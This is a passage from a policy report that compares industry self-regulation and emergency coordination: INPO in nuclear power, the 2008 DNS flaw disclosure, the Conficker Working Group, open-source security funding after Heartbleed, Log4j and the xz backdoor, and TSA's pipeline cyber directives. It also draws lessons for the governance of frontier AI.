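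Regulators have come to rely on the institute. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and a former NRC official said the agency had in effect delegated some authority over training to INPO. Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. Reducing inspections is risky if companies like the old Philadelphia Electric take INPO seriously mainly because the NRC can close their plants.

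### Secrecy and candour

INPO's founders expected it to be fairly open. Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that evaluation results would become part of the public record. Lee corrected him slightly, saying that each utility would decide whether to publish its results, though every one he had asked intended to. INPO later kept both its evaluations and its grades confidential.

People who live near a plant therefore cannot find out what its most thorough inspectors think of it, or whether INPO has been lenient with a member that pays its dues. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for its copies of INPO reports under freedom-of-information law. The NRC refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, partly so that companies would keep giving the government information voluntarily.

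The industry replies that candour depends on secrecy. A shift supervisor may not admit a mistake to a visiting engineer if a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer will read the report. Executives would also dispute a public grade far harder than a private one, and INPO might soften its grades to avoid disputes. This argument is convincing for interviews and reports of mistakes, but weaker for the final grade, which neighbours could use without learning who had said what.

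NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations at the plants, so the evaluations can be kept from the public without being kept from the regulator. The arrangement depends on the regulator asking good questions about what it reads. Neither the NRC nor INPO asked such questions in time at Davis-Besse, and local residents had no way to ask them.

### Which conditions AI shares

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government considered copying INPO for offshore drilling. A presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, invited INPO's leaders to testify. Its co-chairman William Reilly said that any similar body for oil companies would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The commission later wrote that industries tend to police themselves where the technology is complex, few people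 have the expertise, governments struggle to match private salaries, and each company's reputation depends on the others. It also found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for the industry, had lobbied for years against a mandatory safety system. INPO, by contrast, says that it cannot act as an advocate for nuclear power. The oil industry nevertheless set up its new safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute.

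Like nuclear power, frontier AI is complex and has few experts. Its developers could also learn from one another's mishaps, since Anthropic's and Meta's tests in 2026 had a fault in common. A system like INPO's for reporting events could quickly warn other developers once somebody had noticed such a fault. But developers would first have to get better at noticing these cases, because Anthropic found its own only when it went back through old test runs.

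It is less clear that an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others. Households could not switch to another utility after Three Mile Island, but a business that loses confidence in one AI model can buy a competitor's, so an accident may even bring a developer's rivals new customers. Developers would have the utilities' motive only if they expected an accident to bring restrictions on all of them.

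Competition would also make the inspections harder to organise. INPO sends one utility's engineers to spend days inside another utility's plant. An AI company would hesitate to let a rival's researchers examine its unreleased models, and the record of a failed test can reveal how the company trains them. Antitrust lawyers worried about INPO even though its members hardly competed, and they would have more reason to worry about an AI institute. The institute would therefore probably need permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor and clear legal permission to share safety findings.

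AI developers have no equivalent of a reactor's operating licence, which the NRC could use to keep Peach Bottom shut until its management changed. The outside auditors envisaged in the voluntary White House accord of 2026 would have no such power behind them. AI developers also have no mutual insurer. NEIL can bill its members for an accident at another member's plant, but if one AI company's agent damages a hospital's computers, the other developers owe nothing. The government could create a similar incentive by requiring developers to hold insurance, but a mutual would still need a way to compare their risks. Nuclear plants all count automatic shutdowns in much the same way, but AI companies and their critics do not yet agree on what counts as an incident.

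INPO now has trouble recruiting companies that resemble AI developers. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, but Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined its programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of the newcomers come from Silicon Valley and have never built a reactor. One, Oklo, hoped to join within the year, while an adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for small reactors. INPO says it is in talks with many others, and insurers may press them to join once they have reactors to insure.

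## Closed technical groups: the DNS flaw of 2008 and the Conficker worm

In 2008 and 2009, two groups of internet engineers worked on security threats without the permanent institute, budget, inspectors or insurer that American nuclear operators had. The first met in secret to repair a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find one another. The second tried to block contact between the Conficker worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and whoever had written it. Both groups had a plan within days of first meeting, and some people took part in both.

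### A flaw in the internet's directory

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses computers use. A computer usually sends its query to a server at its internet provider. If that server has no stored answer, it queries a root server at the top of the directory. The root server directs it to the server for .com, which directs it to Google's own server, which returns the address. The provider's server then stores the answer for a set time, from seconds to days, to avoid repeating the lookup.

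An attacker who gets a DNS server to store a false address can send everyone who relies on that server to a fake bank website. To do so, the attacker has to answer the server's query before the real source does. As a safeguard, each query carries a random number with 65,536 possible values, and the server ignores replies with the wrong number. An attacker can guess the number, but if the real answer arrives first, the server stores it and doesn't send that query again until the answer expires.

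Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, was looking for a faster way to deliver video when he found how to avoid that wait. The attacker makes the server look up names that do not exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server has no stored answers for these names, so each one gives the attacker another chance to guess. A forged reply can also include a false address for the server in charge of all of google.com, so one correct guess can divert all its traffic. Kaminsky's tests took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). E-mail and the certificates that identify banking websites also depend on DNS, so an attacker could have intercepted messages or forged certificates.

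No single company could fix the flaw, because it lay in the design of DNS. Kaminsky explained in eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* that any vendor's software was vulnerable if it followed the design correctly.

### Fourteen weeks of secrecy

Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, president of the non-profit that maintained the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in under a minute and told him never to describe it over a mobile phone again. On 19 March 2008 they brought in CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of security flaws to affected companies. Twelve days later, 16 experts met at Microsoft's offices in Redmond, Washington. Some had flown in from as far away as Finland, and many learned why they were meeting only when Kaminsky began to speak, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet We Have a Problem*.

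They settled on a partial fix. Most DNS servers sent all their questions from the same numbered port, a kind of return address within the machine. If a server instead picked a random port for each question, a forger would have to guess both the port and the random number. This cut the chance of a correct guess from one in 65,536 to about one in a billion, by the figures in Faber's *Responsible Disclosure* (2008), a CERT case study. The attack would still work in principle but would take far longer.

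The fix also hid what Kaminsky had discovered. But attackers routinely study patches to learn what they repair, so the first company to release one would have endangered the customers of all the others. The group therefore agreed to release all the patches on the same day, 8 July. Kaminsky would withhold the details for about another month, until the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, to give server operators time to install the patch.

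CERT then had to find every other company with an affected product without revealing why it was asking. It first sent a survey to learn who had written their own DNS software. It then sent a second round of encrypted messages with the technical explanation and the timetable. CERT contacted about 150 vendors in all, and more than 80 joined the release, according to *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008).

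When a flaw affects many products, coordinated disclosure generally follows the same order. The finder tells someone he trusts, a small group designs the fix, and a coordinator tells the companies that must act, as late and as privately as possible. The companies then release their fixes together, and the finder publishes last. Telling the companies is the riskiest step because any of them could leak the flaw. In the DNS case, none of the 150 vendors did so in the 14 weeks between the Redmond meeting and the release.

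### The leak and the unpatched servers

After the patch was released, several respected researchers suspected that Kaminsky was advertising his conference talk, and they resented his request that they not speculate. Server administrators complained that they had to decide whether to alter a system on which their whole organisation depended without knowing what danger the patch removed, and that the patch did not work properly with some company firewalls. Kaminsky won over two of the sceptics by explaining the flaw to them privately, but he could not do that for every administrator.

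On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought open discussion would do more good than silence, published a guess at the flaw. A detailed explanation then appeared on the website of Matasano Security, which employed one of the converted sceptics. Matasano withdrew it quickly, but copies had already spread. Two days later Metasploit, a project that publishes sample attacks for testing, had a working attack. CERT had confirmation of real attacks by 30 July. In one, an altered AT&T server sent people looking for Google to a page of advertisements.

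Slightly more than half of servers were probably safe when the details leaked on 21 July. Faber identified vulnerable servers by watching network traffic for those that still used a fixed port. In one sample, 62 per cent were vulnerable at the start. The share fell by about ten percentage points in the first week and then by about eight points a week, which would leave roughly 45 per cent exposed by the time of the leak. Claburn reports that, among servers whose owners chose to test them on Kaminsky's website, 85 per cent were vulnerable on 8 and 9 July and just over 50 per cent on 25 July. By early August about a quarter of Faber's sample was still vulnerable, while Kaminsky put the figure for the whole internet at 30 to 40 per cent.

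Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough and that the leak let attacks begin before patching was complete. He is probably right about the servers whose owners were going to patch them, but a longer silence would have made little difference to the rest. eSecurity Planet's *The Black Hat Kaminsky DNS Flaw* reports that Vixie was still complaining eight years later that some people had never installed the patch.

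It is less clear how much protection the silence after 8 July could have given. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought a leak was inevitable because too many people knew the secret and others were clever enough to work it out. The researcher Pieter de Boer found the flaw on his own 51 hours after the announcement. Claburn thought the known and suspected variants of the attack made Kaminsky's secrecy look wiser, but a capable criminal could have found the flaw as quickly as de Boer did. The secrecy before 8 July was more useful, because until then nobody had a patch to install.

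### A worm that changed its meeting place every day

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Conficker, a worm that spread through that flaw, appeared four weeks later. One security company estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, and the worm infected millions of them.

Conficker did little damage by itself. It joined infected computers into a botnet, a network its author could control remotely, and waited for instructions. Older botnets got instructions from a few fixed addresses, which defenders could shut down. Each Conficker machine instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried them all. The author could do the same calculation, register one of the names and leave instructions there. The machines accepted only files with the author's digital signature, so neither a rival criminal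 nor a defender could take them over by registering a name.

Researchers reverse-engineered the worm, reproduced the calculation and could then list the domain names for any future day. If they registered those names first, the worm's author could not use them to send instructions. The researchers could also point the names at their own servers, known as sinkholes, and record which infected machines connected.

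This was simple but expensive. FireEye, a security company, had tried it against another botnet in late 2008, but ran out of money after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. Support Intelligence, another security company, was soon registering 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense. That number is consistent with the two versions of the worm then in circulation, each with its own list of 250. On 28 January 2009 Support Intelligence asked for help from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, according to ICANN's own chronology, *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010).

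Other companies, including Symantec and Microsoft, helped pay for the names, but the lasting solution was to stop paying for them. On 3 February, at a conference in Atlanta, ICANN's managers met researchers, Microsoft, an FBI representative and the registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. A registry keeps the list of names under one ending, called a top-level domain, and can refuse to register a name. The registries agreed to block Conficker's names, and ICANN waived its fees. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, with a $250,000 reward for information leading to the conviction of Conficker's author, the group's members had already secured every name for the next ten days.

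The group became known as the Conficker Working Group. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), usually called the "Lessons Learned" report, lists 30 member organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco, Facebook, the antivirus companies Symantec, Kaspersky and McAfee, several registries, and researchers from Georgia Tech and the non-profit institute SRI International. Vixie attended the Atlanta meeting, and his organisation also joined the group.

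### Why one gap was enough

The worm's author evidently followed the group's work. Within weeks he released a version that made blocking far harder and would begin using its new list on 1 April.

| Version | Appeared | Names a day | Top-level domains | What each machine tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 | All of them, every 3 hours |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 | All of them, every 2 hours |
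| C | February–March 2009 | 50,000 | 110 | 500 chosen at random, once a day |

The number of names had risen 200-fold, but the number of registries was the greater problem. A registry can automatically block a long list of names, but nobody could block a name under .pl or .ke without the help of the Polish or Kenyan registry. ICANN had never tried to organise an emergency response with all the country registries, and some of its contacts were out of date or the wrong people.

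*Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes the worm's algorithm in enough detail to calculate the effect of a registry failing to act. Each day, version C generated 50,000 domain names across 116 endings, or about 430 per ending. If the registry for one ending had done nothing and the worm's author had registered all 430 of its names, a machine that tried 500 of the day's names at random would have had a chance of (115/116)^500, or about 1.3 per cent, of missing all of them. The author could therefore have reached nearly 99 per cent of active machines in a day, provided that his servers could handle the traffic.

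The worm's author could have used fewer names if he had been willing to wait. Each infected machine tried 500 of 50,000 names a day, so one registered name would reach about 1 per cent of the machines in a day. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) estimated that registering one name a day would reach a third of them within a month. Allowing for machines that would find his names more than once lowers that to about 26 per cent. But version C could also pass files directly between infected machines, so he could have started with even a small share of them.

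Versions A and B left the defenders less room for error, because every infected machine tried every name on the list. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register two names, mainly through human error, and the worm's author used the lapse to upgrade more machines to version C. (The Rendon Group elsewhere gives the number as three.) In all, nearly a million computers moved to version C.

### What the block achieved

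The Rendon Group, a contractor for the US Department of Homeland Security, interviewed 15 members of the working group and let them correct a draft of its report. The report describes failures openly, but its assessment of the successes comes largely from the members themselves. They considered their main achievement to be keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet.

This claim is well supported for versions A and B. The worm's author used the names the group missed in March, so he was trying to get through, and the Rendon Group knew of no later slip. The claim is weaker for version C. The report says the group blocked every name on 1 April, but it also says a few country registries believed blocking would break local rules, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. Piscitello writes that some registries refused to act without a court order and that ICANN never expected complete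 participation. On 8 April the worm's author sent version C machines an update anyway, through direct connections between them that blocking domain names could not affect. The update installed a program that sent spam and tried to sell people fake antivirus software. As far as the Rendon Group knew, he never used the botnet again. Members could not tell whether they had deterred him, whether the publicity had frightened him or whether he had never planned anything worse.

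One member called the effort to clean infected machines an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried version A or B. The group could block a domain name without the cooperation of the infected computers' owners, but it had no authority to repair those computers and no organised way of reaching the owners' internet providers. Many of the owners used pirated copies of Windows and rarely installed updates. No one identified the worm's author either, although members regarded that as a job for the police.

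The DNS group had a similar problem with owners who did not install the patch. Both groups succeeded at tasks their own members could carry out but did much worse at tasks that depended on outsiders.

The members complained bitterly about the US government. One described its participation as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", a remark that Route Fifty (2011) repeated when the report came out. That was an exaggeration, since the government funded SRI's analysis of the worm and an FBI representative attended the Atlanta meeting. But officials on the mailing lists took information and gave little back. Some presented members' research word for word in classified briefings without naming its source. This was risky as well as rude, because a second agency might have mistaken the copy for independent confirmation. The government's own emergency response team did not join the mailing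 list until mid-March.

Members disagreed about what they wanted from the government instead. Some thought fighting worms was not the state's job, and others worried that having an American official in charge would have made it harder to work with foreign registries. China's registry had surprised the group by agreeing to help quickly.

### Speed and its price

The DNS group had a plan 12 days after first contacting CERT, and the Conficker group had its block working about two weeks after setting up a mailing list. Asilomar took 19 months to go from a warning to interim rules. But the scientists at Asilomar had to judge a whole field of research, while the engineers had to change how a server chose a port or stop anyone from registering the domain names on a list. Such narrow tasks are also far easier than replacing encryption across whole industries, which the US agencies urged in their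 cryptography warning of December 2026.

Both groups also included people who could make the necessary changes themselves. An engineer who maintains DNS software can change it, and a registry can block a domain name the same day. Neither group had to persuade a legislature or negotiate a declaration before starting work. When the Conficker group turned to publicity, members quarrelled over who was taking credit, and talking to journalists took time they needed for registering names.

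Trust saved the most time. Busy people already knew Vixie, so he could tell them to get on a plane without saying why. One member of the Conficker group guessed that 80 to 90 per cent of its participants had worked together on similar efforts before. Hugging Face had no such network during the attack of July 2026.

Outsiders could not easily join these networks. One researcher who joined the Conficker group late said that "nobody invited us", and a colleague of his stayed away because he assumed he needed an invitation, though nobody had meant to exclude them. After the group opened to the country registries, its mailing list grew to at least 300 people by late March. The list became too unwieldy for making decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. A core group of about a dozen, largely self-selected, made the important decisions on a separate list.

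The group had no mandate either. It could ask registries to block names but could not make them continue, and some country registries later announced that they would stop blocking version C. Blocking was a burden on the registries. Afilias, which ran .info, had blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass a million within the year, according to InternetNews.com's *Conficker*. Volunteers with other jobs did much of the daily work on nights and weekends, and many burned out. The group could not discipline volunteers who missed a name, because they would have left. Several members thought a paid staff of two or three might have prevented some mistakes. One believed that Zeus, a program criminals used to steal money, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

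The group also did not answer to the public. Its lists sometimes included domain names that belonged to real businesses. One was a Southwest Airlines address that millions of infected machines would have tried to contact on 13 March if the airline had not redirected it to the group's servers. Members researched each case, and the registry took down any site they could not confirm was legitimate. They made few mistakes and quickly reversed those they learned of, but an owner who disagreed could complain only to the people who had closed the site.

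ICANN tried to make this kind of response somewhat more formal without slowing it down. It created an expedited process through which a registry facing a security emergency can ask ICANN to waive a term of its contract for as long as the threat lasts. The process covers endings such as .com and .info, but not the country endings on version C's list. If a similar worm appeared, ICANN would again have to persuade the country registries one by one.

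## Open-source software summits, 2014 to 2022: what became of the pledges

Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies and governments rely on. This software is open source, meaning anyone may read, copy and change its code for free, and a company can build a product on it without contacting its maintainers. Between 2014 and 2022, serious flaws and attacks prompted technology companies and the US government to hold several meetings and promise money. The pledges ranged from $100,000 a year to $20 billion over five years, but outsiders can trace only a small part of that money to open-source security.

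### Heartbleed and the first fund

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014. OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. It lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one word, claim it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Only a handful of people maintained OpenSSL, and it had been collecting about $2,000 a year, according to SecurityWeek.

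Seventeen days later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) names twelve founding backers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Dell, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NetApp, Rackspace and VMware. Each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, according to Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security*. Together those pledges came to $3.6 million. Five more companies joined in May, bringing the total to $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014).

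The first money went to OpenSSL, OpenSSH (which administrators use to log in to remote machines) and the Network Time Protocol (which keeps computers' clocks in step). The pledges were easy to check because they had equal shares, a fixed term and named recipients. But they totaled only $1.8 million a year, and the next crisis began in a component that was not one of these three.

### The White House meetings

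On 25 August 2021 President Biden met the heads of Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Alphabet, bankers such as Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, and leaders of energy companies (SiliconANGLE, *White House holds summit to discuss national cybersecurity strategy*, 2021). Insurers and educators also took part. The meeting followed a series of serious attacks and covered cybersecurity in general.

Microsoft and Google made the largest pledges, $20 billion and $10 billion respectively, both over five years. Microsoft also promised $150 million in technical services for federal, state and local governments. IBM said it would train 150,000 people in three years. Among the pledges with a dollar figure, only Google's mentioned open-source software, as one of several purposes, according to the White House's *Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021).

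MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that it was unclear how much of this spending was new. The announcement did not say how much the companies had been spending before, so even a full account of what they spent afterwards would not show how much was new. Part of Microsoft's money was to "deliver advanced security solutions", which could describe ordinary development of the products it sells. Resilience, an insurer, made a smaller promise that was easier to verify. It said it would cover only customers who met a minimum standard of security, much as the nuclear plants' insurer requires membership of INPO.

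Three months later, researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could type a specially written line of text into, say, a login box. When Log4j recorded the text, it would fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it. The flaw became public in December 2021, and on 23 December the White House invited the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Log4j, to a meeting on 13 January 2022.

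This meeting was narrower than the one in August. The published list of participants included technology companies, open-source foundations and federal agencies, but no banks or insurers. They discussed how to prevent flaws, find and repair them, and get repairs installed faster. They announced no sums of money. The White House (2022) pointed to one binding measure, a presidential order of May 2021 that would require companies selling software to the federal government to develop it securely. The order gave no money to open-source volunteers.

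### Ten work streams for $150 million

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation had set up in 2020, turned the discussion into a plan and presented it in Washington on 12 May 2022 to government officials and more than 90 executives from 37 companies. The costs below are first- and second-year totals from OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022).

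| Work stream | What it would do | Two-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Train and certify developers in secure programming | $8m |
| Risk dashboard | Rate the 10,000 most important components | $7.4m |
| Digital signatures | Let users verify who published a program | $17m |
| Memory safety | Rewrite key components in languages that prevent common errors | $7.5m |
| Incident response | Keep 30–40 experts on call to help maintainers | $5.75m |
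| Better scanning | Give maintainers tools and experts to find flaws | $26m |
| Code audits | Review 50 critical projects in the first year, then 200 a year | $53m |
| Data sharing | Find out which components matter most | $3.9m |
| Software inventories | Help companies list the components in their products | $3.2m, second year not estimated |
| Supply chains | Secure the ten main systems for building and distributing code | $16.2m |

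The plan's total was about $148 million, plus or minus 50 per cent, so the real cost might have been from $74 million to $222 million. The plan's table left out a one-off $10 million for digital signatures that the text mentions. Most of the money would have paid salaries, at an assumed $300,000 a year for each technical post, including overheads.

Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged more than $30 million, about a fifth of the estimate, according to the Linux Foundation (2022), which gives an individual figure only for Microsoft, $5 million. The Linux Foundation called the pledges funding, whereas Cybersecurity Dive, which reviewed the effort in 2025, described them as services, infrastructure and personnel. Loaned engineers can be as useful as cash, but their dollar value depends on who estimates it.

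### Following the money

The rest of the $150 million did not arrive in the first year. Brian Behlendorf, who then ran OpenSSF, said in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the figure was "true north", a direction to aim for. He said the companies that pledged $30 million had asked OpenSSF to develop the projects and prove them, rather than handing over cash on the day. He had also hoped that cyber insurers would contribute.

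The easiest spending to trace is that of Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that pays for security staff, audits and tools. Google and Microsoft started it with $5 million in February 2022, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*, three months before the May summit and the plan, so its founding was not a result of the summit. Alpha-Omega raised $7.5 million in 2022, by Behlendorf's account, and made grants of about $2 million. In 2024 it gave nearly $4.5 million, funded by AWS, Google and Microsoft, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts investment in critical projects at $5.8 million for 2025. The grants and investment for these three years total a little over $12 million, about a twelfth of what the plan called for over two years. The total excludes grants made in 2023 and the time of employees whom companies paid directly.

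Aeva Black, who led CISA's open-source programme for two years, told Cybersecurity Dive that the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". David Nalley of AWS replied that Amazon was investing more than it did just after the Log4j flaw was disclosed. Both may be right, since Nalley was speaking only for Amazon. The Biden administration also promised $11 million for open-source security in August 2024, but Black said that its successor was not following through. CISA said it remained "laser-focused" on the subject.

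### What the programmes built and dropped

Digital signing made the most visible progress. Sigstore, a free service from OpenSSF, lets developers sign a program without having to guard a secret key for years, and records each signature in a public log. It opened for general use in October 2022. Less than a year later the log held more than 32 million entries from over 17,000 projects, according to OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023). The number of separate identities using Sigstore each month rose from 5–6 million in January 2025 to 14–15 million in September. OpenSSF's target was to reach 1,000 of the 10,000 most important projects, and these totals do not show whether it did. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in data centres, was already adopting Sigstore when the plan came out.

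Paid maintainers and audits are easier to connect to particular grants. In 2024 Alpha-Omega helped pay for security teams at ten organisations, including those behind the programming languages Python and Rust. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, got a full-time security engineer and shortened its response times. FreeBSD, a free operating system, received $137,500 and used part of it to hire the security company Synacktiv, which found that an attacker inside one virtual machine could take over the physical computer running it. FreeBSD's developers fixed the flaw. Ideally, a temporary grant leads recipients to budget for security themselves, and Alpha-Omega (2024) reported that the Rust and Eclipse foundations had begun to do so.

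Other work streams stalled. In 2023 the emergency team of 30 to 40 experts was still a proposal, and OpenSSF had only a prototype of the risk dashboard. Some new education projects had no funding. Developers rewrote several components in safer languages, but Nalley said many of the new versions were not widely adopted. His team had to redo its version of sudo, a basic tool for controlling administrators' access, because Linux distributors objected that it depended on too many other components.

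The programmes also did little to get users to install fixes, since funding maintainers cannot make a company update its own systems. Nearly four years after the Log4j flaw became public, the defective version still accounted for 13 per cent of Log4j downloads, an OpenSSF official told Cybersecurity Dive. Server owners had been just as slow to install the DNS patch of 2008.

### The xz backdoor

An attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in most versions of Linux, tested the remedies in 2024. One overworked volunteer had maintained XZ Utils. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending him useful contributions, gained his trust and obtained the right to publish new versions. Early that year Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its author into many servers through OpenSSH. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March while investigating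 why logins had become about half a second slower. Most Linux users had not yet received the altered version.

The weakness that Heartbleed exposed in 2014 therefore still existed ten years later. OpenSSH had been among the first projects to receive money after Heartbleed, but Jia Tan attacked it through XZ Utils, a separate project whose maintainer had too little help. Jia Tan was already working on XZ Utils while OpenSSF was writing its plan. Signatures would not have stopped the attack, because they prove who published a program, and Jia Tan had permission to publish. A second trusted maintainer might have prevented it, because the volunteer who ran the project was exhausted and so welcomed a stranger's help. But to pay for a second maintainer, a funder would have had to pick XZ Utils in advance from thousands of similar projects.

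The response to the XZ Utils attack went better. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, said it benefited from the agency's work in the preceding years to make sure that people could reach one another in an incident.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Funding has grown since 2022, though from a low level. OpenSSF's technical committee gave $663,248 to 14 of its own initiatives in 2025, compared with $100,000 to five the year before. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, runs a separate fund that gives projects money and a three-week security course. By February 2026 it had paid $1.38 million to 138 projects, or $10,000 a project, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026). The participants had published 191 newly found flaws and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. But $10,000 would pay for less than two weeks of a technical post at the rate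 OpenSSF assumed in its plan.

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, OpenAI, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub gave a further $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. They did so because AI tools now find flaws so quickly that volunteer maintainers can't assess all the automated reports, as Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives $12.5 million for open source security* explains. Some of the donors sell these tools, so the grant partly pays to deal with a side effect of their own products.

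European law may produce steadier support. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make businesses responsible for the security of the open-source components they use, which gives companies that never pledged anything a reason to help maintain them. Behlendorf criticized an early draft in 2023 because it would have put costly duties on people who merely published code.

### Staff time and attention

Defenders of the summits object that counting only dollars misses most of what companies contributed. The Linux Foundation stressed in *Open Source Software Security* that organisations were setting aside staff as well as the $30 million. Google, for example, formed an Open Source Maintenance Crew of engineers to work with outside projects. An informal poll in 2022 found that OpenSSF's supporters already employed nearly 100 people full-time on open-source security. At OpenSSF's rate of $300,000 a post,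 those employees cost almost $30 million a year, about as much as the total pledged that May.

Attention mattered too. Black said that CISA's advocacy helped specialists inside technology companies persuade their employers to keep their promises. Arnaud Le Hors of IBM has seen more businesses accept that they can't leave repairs to volunteers. Both effects are plausible results of a president and his officials taking up the subject, though neither would appear in a list of grants.

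But companies can assign and withdraw staff without announcing it. According to Black, several of the companies began moving developers from open-source security to AI around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, six months after the May summit. Most of the Microsoft specialists Black had worked with went to AI teams. Microsoft did not dispute this account but said it remained deeply involved, and Google said it was still investing substantially. Outsiders could have checked these claims if the companies had published a yearly count of the people assigned to the work. The companies that signed the August 2026 letter on cyber defence could publish such a count with little effort.

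## Emergency rules for pipelines and power grids

In May 2021, the Biden administration ordered the country's main pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, three months before the president asked technology executives for pledges. It did not need the companies' consent or a new law, because Congress had already given the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) the power to issue security rules immediately. The electricity industry had adopted an emergency cyber standard in 2003, but it had no legal force, and mandatory rules did not follow until 2008.

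### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had halted operations because of ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment for the key. A criminal group called DarkSide had hit Colonial's business computers, and the company stopped the flow of fuel as a precaution. The shutdown lasted a week and affected 5,500 miles of pipeline serving the East Coast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

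TSA had been visiting pipeline companies since 2003 to go through a questionnaire on their security, and Congress had specifically recognised its responsibility for pipelines in 2007. But the visits and TSA's security guidelines were both voluntary, and the agency did not track which companies followed the guidelines.

TSA issued its first mandatory directive on 26 May, effective two days later. Companies had to report cyber incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 12 hours (Federal Register notice). They had seven days to name a coordinator and a deputy so that officials could reach somebody at any hour (Nextgov, *Pipeline Companies Have One Week to Identify Cybersecurity Coordinators Under TSA Directive*, 2021). They also had 30 days to review their security and report any gaps, according to a 2021 announcement by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA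 and CISA. The short deadlines were reasonable because a company could do all this without buying or altering any equipment.

The second directive, issued on 19 July, was much more demanding. It required companies to install specific technical protections, plan for an attack and test their defences. TSA wrote it in coordination with CISA and the departments of energy and transportation, which knew more about cyberattacks and pipelines than TSA did.

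An American agency usually has to wait at least 30 days after publishing a final rule before it takes effect. That wait alone is longer than the 20 days between Colonial's announcement and the first directive. TSA could skip the normal rulemaking procedure because a federal law, 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), lets its head issue a directive when transport security requires immediate action. Such a directive needs no public comment or prior approval from the secretary of homeland security, according to TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*.

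The Transportation Security Oversight Board reviews a directive after TSA issues it, and the directive lapses after 90 days unless the board ratifies it. The board has seven members, including the secretary of homeland security, and ratified the second directive in full on 17 August, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *TSOB Ratifies TSA Pipeline Security Directive #2* (2021). Its members are senior officials of the same administration, so they can restrain an agency that acts rashly but are unlikely to oppose a policy the president wants. TSA also set the first directive to expire on 28 May 2022, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021).

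### From methods to outcomes

Pipeline companies objected that the measures in the second directive suited office networks better than industrial equipment. An office computer can restart overnight to install an update, but a controller that opens valves may have to run continuously, and restarting it can stop the flow of fuel. Following a rule written for offices could therefore have caused the kind of interruption the rule was meant to prevent. Some older controllers also don't support multi-factor authentication.

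On 21 July 2022 TSA reissued the directive for another year and rewrote it to require results instead of specific methods, after what TSA (2022) called extensive input from the industry. A company now had to identify the computer systems its operations depended on and write a plan to protect them. The plan had to include measures to separate networks, control who could use them and monitor continuously for intruders. Separating networks directly addressed the problem at Colonial, since a pipeline is easier to keep running if ransomware in the billing office cannot reach the pumps.

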